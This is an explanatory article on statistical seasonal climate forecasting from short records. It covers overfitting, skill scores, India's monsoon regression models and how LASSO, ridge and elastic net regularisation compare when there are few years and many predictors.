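# Sparse linear regression and more complex regularised models in seasonal climate prediction from short records

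## Seasonal forecasting from a short climate record

Seasonal climate forecasting estimates, weeks or months ahead, whether a coming season will be wetter, drier, warmer or cooler than usual in a given region. Forecasters use two main types of model. A dynamical model simulates the physics of the atmosphere and ocean forward from current conditions. A statistical model relates conditions measured before each past season to the weather that followed, on the assumption that the relationship will hold next time.

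The statistical approach suffers from a shortage of data. Most records cover 30 to 100 years, while the possible predictors number from dozens to thousands. A forecaster can use a very small model, such as a linear regression on one ocean temperature, or a machine-learning model that uses far more predictors. The short record also makes it hard to test which model forecasts better.

### Where the predictability comes from

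A seasonal forecast predicts a total or average over about three months, not the weather on a particular day. Nobody can predict in August whether it will rain in Nairobi on 14 November, because small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow fast and make forecasts of daily weather useless within a couple of weeks. A three-month total or average can be predicted further ahead because it depends partly on the surface temperature of the tropical oceans, which changes far more slowly than the temperature of the air above. Oettli, Nonaka and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Dynamical and Statistical Modeling to Improve the Prediction*, describe the oceans as the main source of seasonal predictability for both temperature and rainfall.

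Unusually warm water shifts the areas of heavy tropical rain, which can disturb the weather thousands of kilometres away. Climatologists call such a link between distant climates a teleconnection. Mason and Baddour (2008), in *Statistical Modelling*, trace the idea to Gilbert Walker, who was trying to predict the Indian monsoon around 1900 and noticed that droughts in India and Australia often came in the same year.

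The predictand is the quantity a forecaster wants to predict, such as one season's rainfall over a region. A predictor is a quantity already known when the forecast is issued. Many predictors are climate indices, which summarise a large-scale state of the ocean or atmosphere in one number per month. The best known is Niño 3.4, which NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, defines as the average departure from normal sea surface temperature in a box of the central Pacific (5°N to 5°S, 170°W to 120°W). IRI (2013), a climate institute at Columbia University, requires a value above +0.5 °C for El Niño and −0.5 °C or less for La Niña, its cold counterpart.

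The Indian Ocean dipole is a pattern in which temperatures in the west and southeast of the ocean vary in opposite directions. Its index, the Dipole Mode Index, is the temperature departure in the west minus the departure in the southeast. The Southern Oscillation Index is an atmospheric measure, which NOAA's *WRIT Pages* define as surface pressure at Tahiti minus pressure at Darwin. It tends to be negative during El Niño.

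One index can be enough for a usable forecast. Mason and Baddour fit a straight line to 40 years of December–February rainfall at Lusaka, Zambia, with the October value of Niño 3.4 as the only predictor:

rainfall (mm) = 607 − 81 × Niño 3.4 (°C)

An October reading of +1 °C gives a forecast of 526 mm, and −1 °C gives 688 mm. The correlation between the ocean index and rainfall is −0.49, so the line accounts for about a quarter of the year-to-year variance (r² = 0.24). A positive reading makes low rainfall more likely, but rainfall can still be high in any single year.

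### One year, one row

A statistical forecaster's dataset is a table with one row per year. Here is a row for East Africa's "short rains", which fall from October to December. The July index values come from NOAA's *Table of Oceanic Indices* (2019) and *DMI month*, and from the *Island Climate Update 227* (2019) of NIWA, a New Zealand research institute. The rainfall is the Mombasa total from *Extreme rainfall in East Africa October 2019* (Wainwright, Finney and colleagues, 2021).

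| Year | Niño 3.4, July | Dipole Mode Index, July | Southern Oscillation Index, July | Mombasa rainfall, October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | +0.4 °C | +0.80 °C | −0.5 | 942.1 mm |

(Even the entries are a little soft: NIWA gives +0.54 °C for the same month's Niño 3.4.)

The Indian Ocean was unusual that July, while the Pacific was close to normal. Normally, from October to December, westerly winds over the equatorial Indian Ocean carry moisture away from East Africa. When the western side of the ocean is unusually warm and the eastern side unusually cool, those winds weaken or reverse, and East Africa gets wetter. Mombasa received more than three times its normal rainfall. Wainwright and colleagues find that only one short-rains season since 1985, in 1997, was wetter across the region.

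Forecasters need more than the dipole to predict the short rains. NOAA lists a dipole value of +0.79 °C for July 2008, practically the same as in 2019, but the 2008 short rains were mostly drier than usual. *Applications of machine learning to predict seasonal precipitation for East Africa* (Scheuerer, Heinrich-Mertsching and colleagues, 2024) reports this shortfall, although its own model had favoured a wet season that year. Other influences evidently affected the rains. *Meteorological causes of the catastrophic rains of October/November 2019 in equatorial Africa* (Nicholson, Fink and colleagues, 2021) names several, including winds over the central Indian Ocean that can vary independently of the dipole. The natural response is to add more predictors to the model.

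### Few rows, many columns

By convention, n is the number of training years and p is the number of candidate predictors. n grows by only one a year, because each year supplies one case of a given season. Mason and Baddour recommend at least 30 years for most statistical seasonal forecasting models. Pooling different seasons to get more cases is risky because the same ocean state can have opposite effects a month apart. In much of southern Africa, for example, El Niño is associated with more rain in November but less in December and January.

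Extending the record further back does not solve the problem either. CHIRPS, a rainfall dataset that merges satellite estimates with rain gauge measurements, begins in 1981, which gave Scheuerer and colleagues 40 years of data up to 2020. A gauge-only dataset took them back to 1950, but at roughly 5% of their grid points it repeated an identical seasonal pattern every year from 1990 onwards, a clear sign that someone had filled in missing measurements. In some places and seasons, the two datasets also differed considerably in which years were wet and which were dry. Ocean temperature records go back to the mid-19th century but improve markedly only from about the 1950s. Some teleconnections between East African rainfall and distant oceans have also shifted over the decades, so even accurate data from 1955 may lead a model to learn a relationship that no longer holds in 2025.

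Columns, by contrast, are easy to add. NOAA's *Monthly Climate/Ocean Indices (Time-Series)* offers tables of ready-made indices, some in more than one version. Each index also has lags, meaning its values one, two or more months earlier, so six monthly values of 14 indices make 84 columns. Interactions, which let the effect of one index depend on another, multiply the count faster. Scheuerer and colleagues started from 14 predictors and let the effect of each depend on whether any of them was above or below normal, which can add up to 14 × 14 × 2 = 392 columns before any are removed. A forecaster can also skip the indices and use the ocean map itself. A global grid with 10-degree cells has 648 cells, including land, and one with 1-degree cells has 64,800.

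Forecasters often reduce the number of predictors in a map by compressing it into empirical orthogonal functions (EOFs), which are spatial patterns from principal component analysis. The strengths of a few patterns then replace the values at thousands of grid points. Forecasters can also screen predictors, keeping only those that correlate with the predictand, but careless screening can produce false skill.

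### Training years and test years

How well a model fits its training years, the years used to fit it, is a poor guide to how well it will forecast other years, because adding a predictor to an ordinary regression never worsens the fit, even if the predictor is a column of random numbers. With 30 training years and 29 unrelated predictors plus a constant, the regression will generally reproduce every year's rainfall exactly. It will do badly on the thirty-first year because it has overfitted, meaning that it has fitted chance variations in those 30 seasons along with any real signal.

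A fair test therefore needs years that were not used to fit the model. Because the record is short, most researchers use cross-validation. They leave out one year (or a few), fit the model on the rest, forecast what they left out, and repeat until they have forecast every year. The results are called hindcasts, which are forecasts made afterwards for past seasons using only the information a forecaster would have had at the time. Cross-validation does not fully meet that last condition, since the training set for 1995 includes 1996 and later years. A stricter method trains only on earlier years, but it leaves fewer years to test.

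The left-out year must also not influence any earlier decision, including the choice of predictors. Nested cross-validation repeats the predictor selection and tuning inside each training set. For example, Scheuerer and colleagues recalculated their indices and EOFs and reselected their predictors for each omitted year, then split the remaining years into five groups to choose the strength of regularisation.

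### Measuring skill

The baseline throughout is the climatology forecast, which predicts the long-term average every year or, for probability forecasts, gives each category an equal chance. Skill means improvement over that baseline unless a study uses a different one. Climatology can be hard to beat. Scheuerer and colleagues scored SEAS5, the dynamical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on East African rainfall over 1993–2020. It did worse than climatology for the March–May and June–September rains, and clearly better for October–December.

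Three measures recur in the literature. Write fₜ for the forecast in year t, yₜ for what happened, and f̄ and ȳ for their averages over the test years. The correlation is

r = Σ(fₜ − f̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[Σ(fₜ − f̄)² × Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²]

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together. It ignores the size of the errors, so forecasts that are always 200 mm too high, or that vary three times as much as the outcomes, can still have a correlation of 1.

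The mean square error skill score does count the size of the errors. With cₜ for the climatology forecast,

MSSS = 1 − Σ(yₜ − fₜ)² / Σ(yₜ − cₜ)²

A perfect forecast scores 1, climatology scores 0, and anything worse than climatology scores below 0. This score can differ sharply from the correlation r. If the forecasts have the right average and climatology is the mean of the test years, the score equals 2rk − k², where k is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the outcomes. When the signal is weak, forecasts therefore have to stay close to the average to score well. With r = 0.3, forecasts that vary as much as real rainfall (k = 1) score −0.4, while the same forecasts shrunk towards the average (k = 0.3) score +0.09.

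The forecasts in the Lusaka example stay too close to normal. Mason and Baddour sorted 30 cross-validated forecasts into below-normal, normal and above-normal, and 19 of them fell in the normal category. Fourteen of the 30 were correct, compared with ten expected by chance. Stretching the forecasts so that all three categories came up equally often left the number correct at 14, but the number of two-category errors rose from one to four.

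Many forecast centres issue probabilities for these three categories, with boundaries set so that each held a third of past years. For probabilities p of below-normal, normal and above-normal, the Brier score of a single forecast is

BS = (p_below − o_below)² + (p_normal − o_normal)² + (p_above − o_above)²

where o is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the other two. Lower is better. Climatology, with a third on each, always scores 2/3. The Brier skill score is

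BSS = 1 − (average BS of the forecasts) / (average BS of climatology)

A good forecast can have a low skill score. If a forecaster gives 50% to above-normal, 30% to normal and 20% to below-normal, and those are the true probabilities, the Brier score will be 0.38, 0.78 or 0.98 depending on the outcome. The average is 0.62, which gives a skill score of only 0.07. A seasonal forecast with a skill score of 0.05 or 0.10 may therefore be about as good as the climate allows.

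### What "more complex" can mean

The simple alternatives are climatology, a regression on one index like the Lusaka line, and LASSO. LASSO is a linear regression that starts with many candidate predictors and penalises the size of their coefficients, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. This produces a sparse model, which has only a few active predictors. Restraining coefficients in this way is called regularisation.

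A model can be more complex than LASSO in three respects, the first of which is a richer penalty. The elastic net adds a second penalty that helps it handle groups of predictors that move together, as ocean indices often do. It keeps the same predictors and linear relationships, so comparing it with LASSO tests only whether a different way of shrinking the coefficients improves forecasts.

A more complex model can also be a linear model with more features, such as extra lags, extra indices and interactions. For example, a column that equals Niño 3.4 when the dipole is above normal and zero otherwise lets a linear model represent a conditional effect. Adding columns helps only if the information in them outweighs the error from estimating more coefficients with the same few dozen years of data.

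The learner itself can also be nonlinear. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a neural network passes weighted sums of the predictors through curved functions. Either can find curved relationships and conditional effects that nobody specified beforehand. Researchers disagree about whether such effects are strong enough to show up in 30 to 100 cases. Oettli and colleagues, who tried nine machine-learning algorithms on temperatures around Tokyo, argue that linear models miss important nonlinear links between ocean and air temperature, though they add that their small sample made the models harder to calibrate and their skill harder to judge. Mason and Baddour agree that the atmosphere is nonlinear but think a straight line is often a reasonable approximation. Where it isn't, they think the record is probably too short to reveal the right curve.

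When a study changes the penalty, the features and the learner at once, a gain or loss in skill is hard to attribute to any one of them. The choice of baseline matters just as much, because a neural network that beats climatology may have learned only the El Niño signal, which a regression on one index would also capture.

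## How each added predictor costs accuracy

Adding a predictor to a regression means estimating one more coefficient, and the error in that estimate goes into every forecast. A useless predictor adds only this error, and even a predictor with a real but weak link to the predictand can make forecasts less accurate overall.

### The price of a coefficient

Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, picks the coefficients that give the smallest squared error in the training years and puts no penalty on their size. If the predictors and the predictand follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the expected squared error on a new year is

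s² × (n + 1)(n − 2) / (n(n − p − 2))

Ma (2023), in *Predictive Power and Efficient Sample Size in Linear Regression Models*, credits the formula to a 1967 paper by D. Kerridge. It is easier to read as three factors:

s² × (n + 1)/n × (n − 2)/(n − p − 2)

Here s² is the variance that the predictors would leave unexplained even if the forecaster knew the true coefficients. More years of data cannot reduce it, though a better predictor can. The factor (n + 1)/n accounts for the error in estimating the average from only n years. A climatology forecast also has this error, but no other estimation error.

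The last factor accounts for errors in the estimated slopes. A slope error has no effect on the prediction in a year when its predictor is at its average, and a larger effect the further the predictor is from that average. Averaged over all possible training records and new years, slope errors raise the expected error by a fraction p/(n − p − 2), which gives the factor 1 + p/(n − p − 2) = (n − 2)/(n − p − 2). Each added predictor reduces the denominator by 1, so the factor rises slowly at first and then very steeply as p gets close to n.

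If a predictand has variance 1 over a 35-year record and one real predictor explains 30% of it, then s² = 0.7. A regression on that predictor has an expected error of 0.7 × 36/35 × 33/32 = 0.74, against 1.03 for climatology. Adding predictors unrelated to the predictand leaves s² at 0.7 but increases the last factor, so the expected error grows.

| Predictors in the model | Expected error, training years | Expected error, new year | Skill against climatology |
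|---|---|---|---|
| None (climatology) | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0 |
| 1 real | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| 1 real, 3 useless | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 1 real, 6 useless | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 1 real, 9 useless | 0.48 | 1.03 | 0.00 |
| 1 real, 19 useless | 0.28 | 1.83 | −0.78 |
| 1 real, 29 useless | 0.08 | 7.92 | −6.70 |

Adding nine useless predictors to a good one removes all of its skill. Abu-Mostafa's *Learning curves for linear regression* gives the error in the training years as s² × (1 − (p + 1)/n), which falls with each added predictor, so someone who looked only at the fit would choose the model with the most predictors.

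By the same arithmetic, adding a predictor to a model that already has p predictors improves the forecast only if it removes more than 1/(n − p − 2) of the variance still unexplained. With 35 years of data and one predictor already in the model, this threshold is 1/32, or about 3%. With 20 predictors, it is 1/13, or nearly 8%. Adding a real teleconnection that would explain 2% of the remaining variance therefore makes the forecast worse in both cases. With 100 years and one predictor, the threshold is about 1%, so the same teleconnection would be worth including.

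Ma's worked example, from a study of chronic pain, shows how the effect of adding a predictor depends on sample size. Adding the patients' medications to a model with five other predictors raises the calculated error from 0.907 to 0.937 when there are 30 patients, but lowers it from 0.729 to 0.721 when there are 600.

All this assumes independent years, a relationship that stays the same, and predictors that the forecaster chose before looking at the data. Screening predictors against the data also introduces false skill. The formula covers only unpenalised regression with p less than n − 2. LASSO and related methods reduce the loss of accuracy by shrinking the coefficients. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) gives an exact error for Gaussian regressions of any size. It examines "double descent", in which the error peaks when there are about as many parameters as cases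 and can then fall again as the model grows.

### Sixteen predictors for the Indian monsoon

From 1988 to 2002 the India Meteorological Department used a model with 16 predictors to forecast summer monsoon rainfall over the whole country, from June to September, as a percentage of its long-term average. This percentage has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. *Prediction of Indian summer monsoon* (Rajeevan, 2001) lists the predictors, which include Himalayan snow cover, air pressure in Argentina in April, March temperatures on India's east coast, and El Niño in the current and the previous year.

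The department used a "power regression", which raises each predictor to a power before adding them up, and searched for the powers that gave the best correlation with past rainfall. Krishna Kumar, Soman and Rupa Kumar, in *Seasonal Forecasting of Indian Summer Monsoon Rainfall*, object that it was fitted to just 31 years of data. The model has 32 numbers to estimate (16 coefficients and 16 powers), one more than the number of years.

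Even without the powers, the formula gives an expected error of 2.3 times s² for n = 31 and p = 16, so the predictors would have to explain more than 55% of the variance to match climatology. Whether they could is disputed. Rajeevan thought that information from the preceding winter and spring could predict about 80% of the variability, while Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking Indian monsoon rainfall prediction in the context of recent global warming*, put the predictable share at 41% or more.

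Krishna Kumar and colleagues also object that many of the predictors overlapped. Frontline's *Flaws in a forecast model* gives the two El Niño values and the Southern Oscillation Index as examples. Estimating a coefficient for each of these three predictors adds as much error as it would if they did not overlap, yet together they provide little more information than one. Both critiques also question the claim that the model captures nonlinear effects, since its designers picked the predictors for their linear correlation with rainfall.

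In December 2002 the science minister told India's lower house that the model had correctly predicted normal rainfall for the last 14 years, according to the Lok Sabha's *Prediction of Monsoons* (2002). But "normal" covers anything within 10% of the average. According to the list of extreme years in the India Meteorological Department's *Long Range Forecasting of South West Monsoon* (2011), a forecaster who predicted "normal" every spring from 1988 to 2001 would have been right 12 times out of 14.

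The department's forecasts look less accurate when judged by percentage than by category. In 1994 it forecast 92% of average rainfall and India got 110%. In 1997 it forecast 92% again and India got 102%, which Rajeevan counts as a correct prediction because both numbers are in the normal category. He gives a root mean square error of 7.6 percentage points for 1988–2000, nearly double the model's stated error of 4. The magazine Frontline found that rainfall fell outside that stated margin in nine years, about 70% of the total. Researchers including DelSole and Shukla (2002) found that the model had recently done no better than climatology.

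The model did not predict the drought of 2002, when rainfall was 54% below normal in July and 19% below normal over the whole season.

### The replacements

The department had already replaced four of the 16 predictors in 2000 because their links with the monsoon had weakened. In 2003 it moved to power regressions with eight and ten predictors. The next year rainfall was 13% below average, and the forecasts missed that too. Gadgil, Rajeevan and Nanjundiah (2005), in *Monsoon prediction*, reviewed the department's forecasts from 1932 onwards and concluded that their skill had not improved, despite the changes of model.

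The 2007 system is smaller still, with five predictors for the April forecast and six for the June update. It fits every combination of these predictors, 31 in April and 63 in June, using both ordinary multiple regression and projection pursuit regression, a nonlinear method. It then averages the best models of each kind.

The India Meteorological Department reports root mean square errors of 6.4 percentage points for April and 5.6 for June over 1981–2010, which would be a clear improvement on climatology. It describes those years as an independent test, but its table of predictors lists each one's correlation with rainfall over 1971–2000. If the department used those correlations to choose the predictors, two-thirds of the test years had already influenced the model.

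Real forecasts have been less impressive. The department failed to predict the 2009 season, when rainfall was 22% below average. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.12 between its operational forecasts and observed rainfall for 1989–2012, a period that includes the 16-predictor model and both of its successors. They attribute this mainly to four missed forecasts, in 1994, 2002, 2004 and 2009. Pai, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Performance of the operational and experimental long-range forecasts for the 2015 southwest*, report that the department correctly predicted a large shortfall in 2015, the first time it had ever forecast a deficient monsoon. Still, BasisPoint Insight's *IMD's Monsoon Forecasts* finds that rainfall has been outside the forecast range almost two-thirds of the time since 2003.

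Overfitting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Cutting the predictors from 16 to five or six did not solve the problem, and other kinds of model also performed poorly in the same years. Rajeevan built a regression that compressed five predictors into three principal components and found that its skill was positive from the 1960s into the 1990s but negative in the 1930s and 1940s, and again in the years just before 2001. Dynamical models do not estimate regression coefficients from the rainfall record, yet Wang and colleagues found that the average of five of them correlated 0.63 with monsoon rainfall for 1960–1988 and only 0.09 for 1989–2005. The monsoon's links with the oceans had probably changed. A model with many coefficients is poorly suited to such changes because estimating the coefficients requires a long, stable record.

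Wang and colleagues' alternative was a linear regression on four predictors. They looked only at sea surface temperature and sea level pressure, and kept signals they could explain physically, such as a change in the temperature contrast across the Pacific during spring. They chose the predictors from data up to 1988, fitted the coefficients to 50 years at a time and forecast the following ten years. The forecasts for 1989–2012 had a correlation of 0.51 with observed rainfall.

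That is far better than −0.12, but the four predictors were also different ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a smaller model. The gain also reflects some hindsight. The researchers looked for a signal of El Niño events centred on the middle of the Pacific because recent studies had linked these events to the monsoon, and a forecaster in 1989 would not have known to look for it.

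### Choosing among linear models

DelSole and Shukla (2002) made a more direct comparison, since their large and small models drew on the same pool of predictors. They fitted linear regressions to different combinations of predictors and used cross-validation to discard those that did badly. They then compared the rest in pairs, testing whether the difference in error variance was larger than chance would produce. Regressions on two or three predictors forecast better on average than regressions on more, including the one that used them all. Sadhuram (2006), in *Long-range forecast of monthly rainfall over India during summer monsoon season*, summarises their result as showing that a minimum number of predictors is enough for accurate forecasts.

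The paper contained a serious mistake. Its most useful predictor appeared to be the average temperature of northern Europe from December to February. In a correction published in 2006, DelSole and Shukla explained that they had used the winter after each monsoon instead of the winter before it. A forecaster in May obviously cannot know the temperature of the following December. When they put in the right winter, and rainfall data that had since been updated, northern Europe was no longer an important predictor. (The department's 2007 system does use a land temperature from north-west Europe, with a correlation of −0.51 over 1971–2000, so the idea has not gone away.)

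The correction removes the best predictor and invalidates any estimate of skill that relied on it. The argument for small models still holds, because estimating coefficients adds error whatever the predictors are.

DelSole (2010) regressed 30 years of monsoon rainfall (1979–2008) on 14 climate indices and the calendar year for a lecture, *Artificial Skill and Overfitting*. The 15 predictors explained 53% of the variance in those years, but 15 columns of random numbers would explain 52% (15/29) on average. Adjusting for the number of predictors reduced the 53% to 2%, and no coefficient was statistically significant at the 5% level.

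DelSole then searched all combinations of the 15 predictors using a criterion that penalises extra predictors. The best-scoring combination was a single index, for a pressure pattern over Scandinavia, which had a correlation of 0.41 with the rainfall. In 1950–1978, which he had not used to choose the index, the correlation was −0.12. Estimating one coefficient adds little error, but DelSole had picked this index as the best of 15. He advises shortening the list of candidates beforehand on grounds that do not depend on the rainfall record, such as physics or independent climate simulations.

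## How LASSO, ridge and elastic net shrink a regression

Least squares uses each coefficient as estimated, including its chance error, whereas penalised regression shrinks the coefficients. Shrinking introduces a bias, because real effects are underestimated, but it reduces the error from estimating coefficients with only a few dozen years of data. In a noisy record, this reduction often outweighs the bias. Ridge regression, LASSO and the elastic net differ in which coefficients they shrink most.

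### The three penalties

Write yₜ for the predictand in year t, as a departure from its average, xₜⱼ for the value of predictor j, and βⱼ for that predictor's coefficient. Least squares minimises the residual sum of squares:

RSS = Σₜ (yₜ − Σⱼ βⱼxₜⱼ)²

The penalised methods add a charge for large coefficients and minimise the total:

- Ridge regression: RSS + λ₂ Σⱼ βⱼ²
- LASSO: RSS + λ₁ Σⱼ |βⱼ|
- Elastic net: RSS + λ₁ Σⱼ |βⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ βⱼ²

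The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalty, and when both are zero, all three methods are plain least squares. The forecaster first puts the predictors on a common scale, because otherwise switching a pressure index from hectopascals to pascals would change the penalty on it. Ridge regression dates from 1970. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced LASSO, and *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) combined the LASSO and ridge penalties.

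LASSO can set coefficients to exactly zero because it penalises their absolute values, whereas ridge penalises their squares and practically never does. With a single predictor, a tiny step from zero towards the least-squares estimate improves the fit in proportion to the size of that estimate. The LASSO penalty is λ₁ times the length of the step, so if the estimate is too small, the penalty outweighs the improvement and the coefficient stays at zero. The ridge penalty grows with the square of the step and is negligible when the step is tiny, so the improvement in fit outweighs it.

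When the predictors are uncorrelated and each column's squares sum to 1, every coefficient has a simple formula. If bⱼ is the least-squares estimate, then

- Ridge regression: bⱼ / (1 + λ₂)
- LASSO: move bⱼ towards zero by λ₁/2, and stop at zero
- Elastic net: do the LASSO step, then divide by (1 + λ₂)

Suppose four uncorrelated indices have least-squares coefficients of 0.45, 0.20, 0.10 and −0.05 for a season's rainfall, with everything measured in standard deviations.

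| Index | Least squares | LASSO (threshold 0.15) | Ridge (divisor 1.5) | Elastic net (threshold 0.075, divisor 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| D | −0.05 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 |

All three methods cut the largest coefficient to 0.30 but shrink the small ones by different amounts. With 35 years of data, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.16, which is too large to determine reliably whether B, C and D have any effect. LASSO does better if they have none, and ridge does better if they do.

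The forecasts differ less than the coefficients do. In a year when A, B and D are one standard deviation above average and C is one below, least squares forecasts rainfall 0.50 standard deviations above average. LASSO gives 0.35, ridge 0.33 and the elastic net 0.38.

With uncorrelated predictors, ridge divides the forecast's departure from the mean by a constant. This can raise the mean square error skill score of a weak forecast, but it does not change the forecast's correlation with the outcomes.

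Zou and Hastie call the elastic net formula above "naïve", because it shrinks the large coefficients twice. Their final version multiplies the result by (1 + λ₂) to undo the second shrinkage. In the example this gives 0.375, 0.125, 0.025 and 0, which is just LASSO with a threshold of 0.075. With uncorrelated predictors, then, the final elastic net has nothing to offer that LASSO lacks. (The name covers both versions. Scheuerer and colleagues minimise the penalised sum and do not rescale.)

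### Indices that move together

Ocean indices are usually correlated with one another. NOAA and NIWA gave slightly different values of Niño 3.4 for July 2019, and a forecaster could easily include both versions in the same regression. Suppose their correlation over the record is 0.98.

The LASSO penalty is the same whether one of two versions of a predictor gets a coefficient of 0.30 or the two split it. If the two columns are identical, the fit is also the same, and Zou and Hastie show that LASSO then has no unique solution. If the columns are nearly identical, LASSO tends to give all the weight to the one that fits the training years slightly better, and leaving out a single year can be enough to change which one it picks. The ridge penalty is 0.30² = 0.09 when one version gets all the weight but only 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045 for an even split, so ridge shares the weight. The elastic net also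 shares it because its penalty includes a ridge term. Zou and Hastie prove that, when the two elastic net coefficients have the same sign, the gap between them is at most a multiple of √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, which shrinks to zero as the correlation ρ between the predictors approaches 1 (λ₂ is the weight on the ridge term).

Whether LASSO keeps the first version or the second makes a big difference to the coefficients and very little to the forecast. If the first version is +1.0 standard deviations in a given year and the second is +1.2, LASSO forecasts 0.30 if it has kept the first and 0.36 if it has kept the second. An even split gives 0.33. Switching from the first version to the second reduces the first version's coefficient from 0.30 to zero, but changes the forecast by only 0.06 standard deviations. This change is typical, because two indices with a correlation of 0.98 usually differ by about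 √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2 standard deviations.

When ocean indices are highly correlated, the list of predictors chosen by LASSO is weak evidence about which ocean matters, even if the forecasts are good. This argument weakens as the correlation falls. At a correlation of 0.7, switching completely from one index to the other would typically change the forecast by 0.23 standard deviations.

Zou and Hastie ran four simulations with correlated predictors to test how much sharing the weight among them helps. The simulation that suits the elastic net best has 50 training cases, 15 real predictors in three groups of five near-copies, and 25 useless predictors. In that simulation, the median error was 46.6 for LASSO, 34.5 for the elastic net and 64.5 for ridge. Across the four simulations, the elastic net's error was 13% to 27% lower than LASSO's.

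The noise in that simulation has a variance of 225, so an error of 46.6 can only be the part that comes from wrong coefficients. Those percentages therefore leave out the noise, which is also part of the error in a real forecast. Adding it back reduces the elastic net's advantage to 3% to 6% of the total forecast error. The simulations were also favourable to every method. Their coefficients and noise levels imply that a perfect model would explain 62% to 79% of the variance, whereas the Lusaka regression on Niño 3.4 explains 24%.

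### Principal components and grouped coefficients

Principal component regression handles overlapping predictors by running least squares on their leading principal components (EOFs, if the predictors form a map) and discarding the rest. As *lassopack* (2019), a paper on regression software, explains, ridge follows a similar principle but shrinks the low-variance components heavily instead of discarding them. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives the weight ridge puts on each component as ζ/(ζ + λ), where ζ is the component's variance.

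For the two versions of Niño 3.4, the principal components are their common part (variance 1.98) and their difference (variance 0.02). With λ = 0.5, ridge keeps 80% of the least-squares effect of the common part and 4% of the effect of the difference. Principal component regression with one component keeps all of the first effect and none of the second. Both methods assume that patterns with little variance have little predictive value. That is sensible for two measurements of the same water, but it could be wrong for a small, distinctive patch of ocean.

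Group LASSO penalises the Euclidean length, √(Σβ²), of a group of coefficients, so the coefficients are either all zero or, usually, all non-zero. Multi-task LASSO applies this penalty to several predictands at once. Scheuerer and colleagues used it to forecast the strengths of several rainfall EOFs over East Africa. They grouped each predictor's coefficients across the EOFs, so that the dipole, for example, is a predictor for every pattern or for none.

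Suppose an index has coefficients of 0.30 and 0.05 for two rainfall patterns. Ordinary LASSO with a threshold of 0.15 reduces them to 0.15 and 0. With uncorrelated predictors, the grouped version multiplies both by 1 − 0.15/0.304, where 0.304 is the length of the pair. This leaves 0.15 and 0.025, so the weak coefficient stays nonzero because it is grouped with the strong one. Other penalties use geography, such as the one in DelSole and Banerjee (2016), *Statistical Seasonal Prediction Based on Regularized Regression*, which makes coefficients vary smoothly from place to place.

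### Few strong predictors or many weak ones

Each penalty corresponds to a prior assumption about the true coefficients. Tibshirani shows that for ridge, the assumption is that they follow a bell curve. For LASSO, it is that they follow a double-exponential distribution, whose sharper peak at zero and fatter tails mean that most coefficients are close to zero and a few are large. Statisticians call a signal sparse if a few large coefficients produce it and the rest are zero, and dense if many small ones do.

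Tibshirani compared the methods on simulated data with 20 cases and eight correlated predictors. He included best subset selection, which searches all combinations of predictors and fits the best one by least squares without shrinkage. Fivefold cross-validation chose the penalty or the subset size. The table gives the median error due to wrong coefficients. Its second column, which follows from his settings, gives the share of variance that a perfect model would explain.

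| True coefficients | Predictable share | Least squares | Best subset | LASSO | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large | 86% | 2.89 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 3.53 |
| Three moderate to large | 70% | 2.79 | 2.44 | 2.43 | 3.21 |
| Eight small and equal | 62% | 6.50 | 9.05 | 5.30 | 2.30 |

The ranking reverses from top to bottom. LASSO is never the worst, which is a good reason to use it when the form of the signal is unknown. But its error is more than twice ridge's when all eight predictors have small effects. For such dense signals, Dicker (2012) proves in *Optimal Estimation and Prediction for Dense Signals in High-Dimensional Linear Models* that, as the number of predictors grows, no method has a smaller worst-case error than ridge.

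A signal can also combine one or two strong predictors with many weak ones. *A lava attack on the recovery of sums of dense and sparse signals* (2015) points out that both LASSO and ridge have problems with such mixtures. Its method splits the signal into a sparse part and a dense part and penalises each separately. El Niño plus many minor influences would be a fairly good example of such a mixture, though the method needs two penalty strengths.

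### When the signal is weak

The signal-to-noise ratio matters as well as the number of real predictors. It is the variance of the predictable part divided by the variance of the noise. A ratio of 1 means a perfect model would explain half the variance. The Lusaka regression explained 24% of the variance, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.32.

Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, report that in their experience models rarely explain half the variance of noisy observational data, and 20% may be more typical. They call 86%, the figure in the top row of the table above, "unheard of". (The first Tibshirani listed also wrote the 1996 paper.)

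Searching for the best subset becomes risky at realistic signal-to-noise ratios. In simulations with 100 cases and ten candidate predictors, LASSO forecast better below a ratio of about 1.2 and best subset selection forecast better above it. With 50 cases and 1,000 candidates, subset selection often did not beat LASSO even at a ratio of 6. LASSO's effective number of fitted parameters equals, on average, the number of predictors it keeps, but a subset of the same size found by searching can have a far higher effective number. The formula for how much each added predictor worsens the forecast assumes no search, so it would make a subset found by searching look better than it is.

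Even a regression on one index counts as best subset selection if the forecaster found the index by searching the rainfall record, as DelSole did with his 15 predictors. These results are not evidence against using an index chosen beforehand on physical grounds.

The simulation closest to a seasonal forecaster's position comes from Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu (2017), in *Subset Selection with Shrinkage*. They generated 40 cases with 60 candidate predictors, of which five had equal real effects. The truth was sparse, which should favour LASSO. Yet at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5, ridge predicted best, although it gave non-zero coefficients to all 55 useless predictors. At high ratios best subset selection won. LASSO's best models kept between 11 and 20 predictors on average, two to four times the true number. (These results average only ten repetitions, and each method had the penalty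 that turned out best, which no real forecaster could know.)

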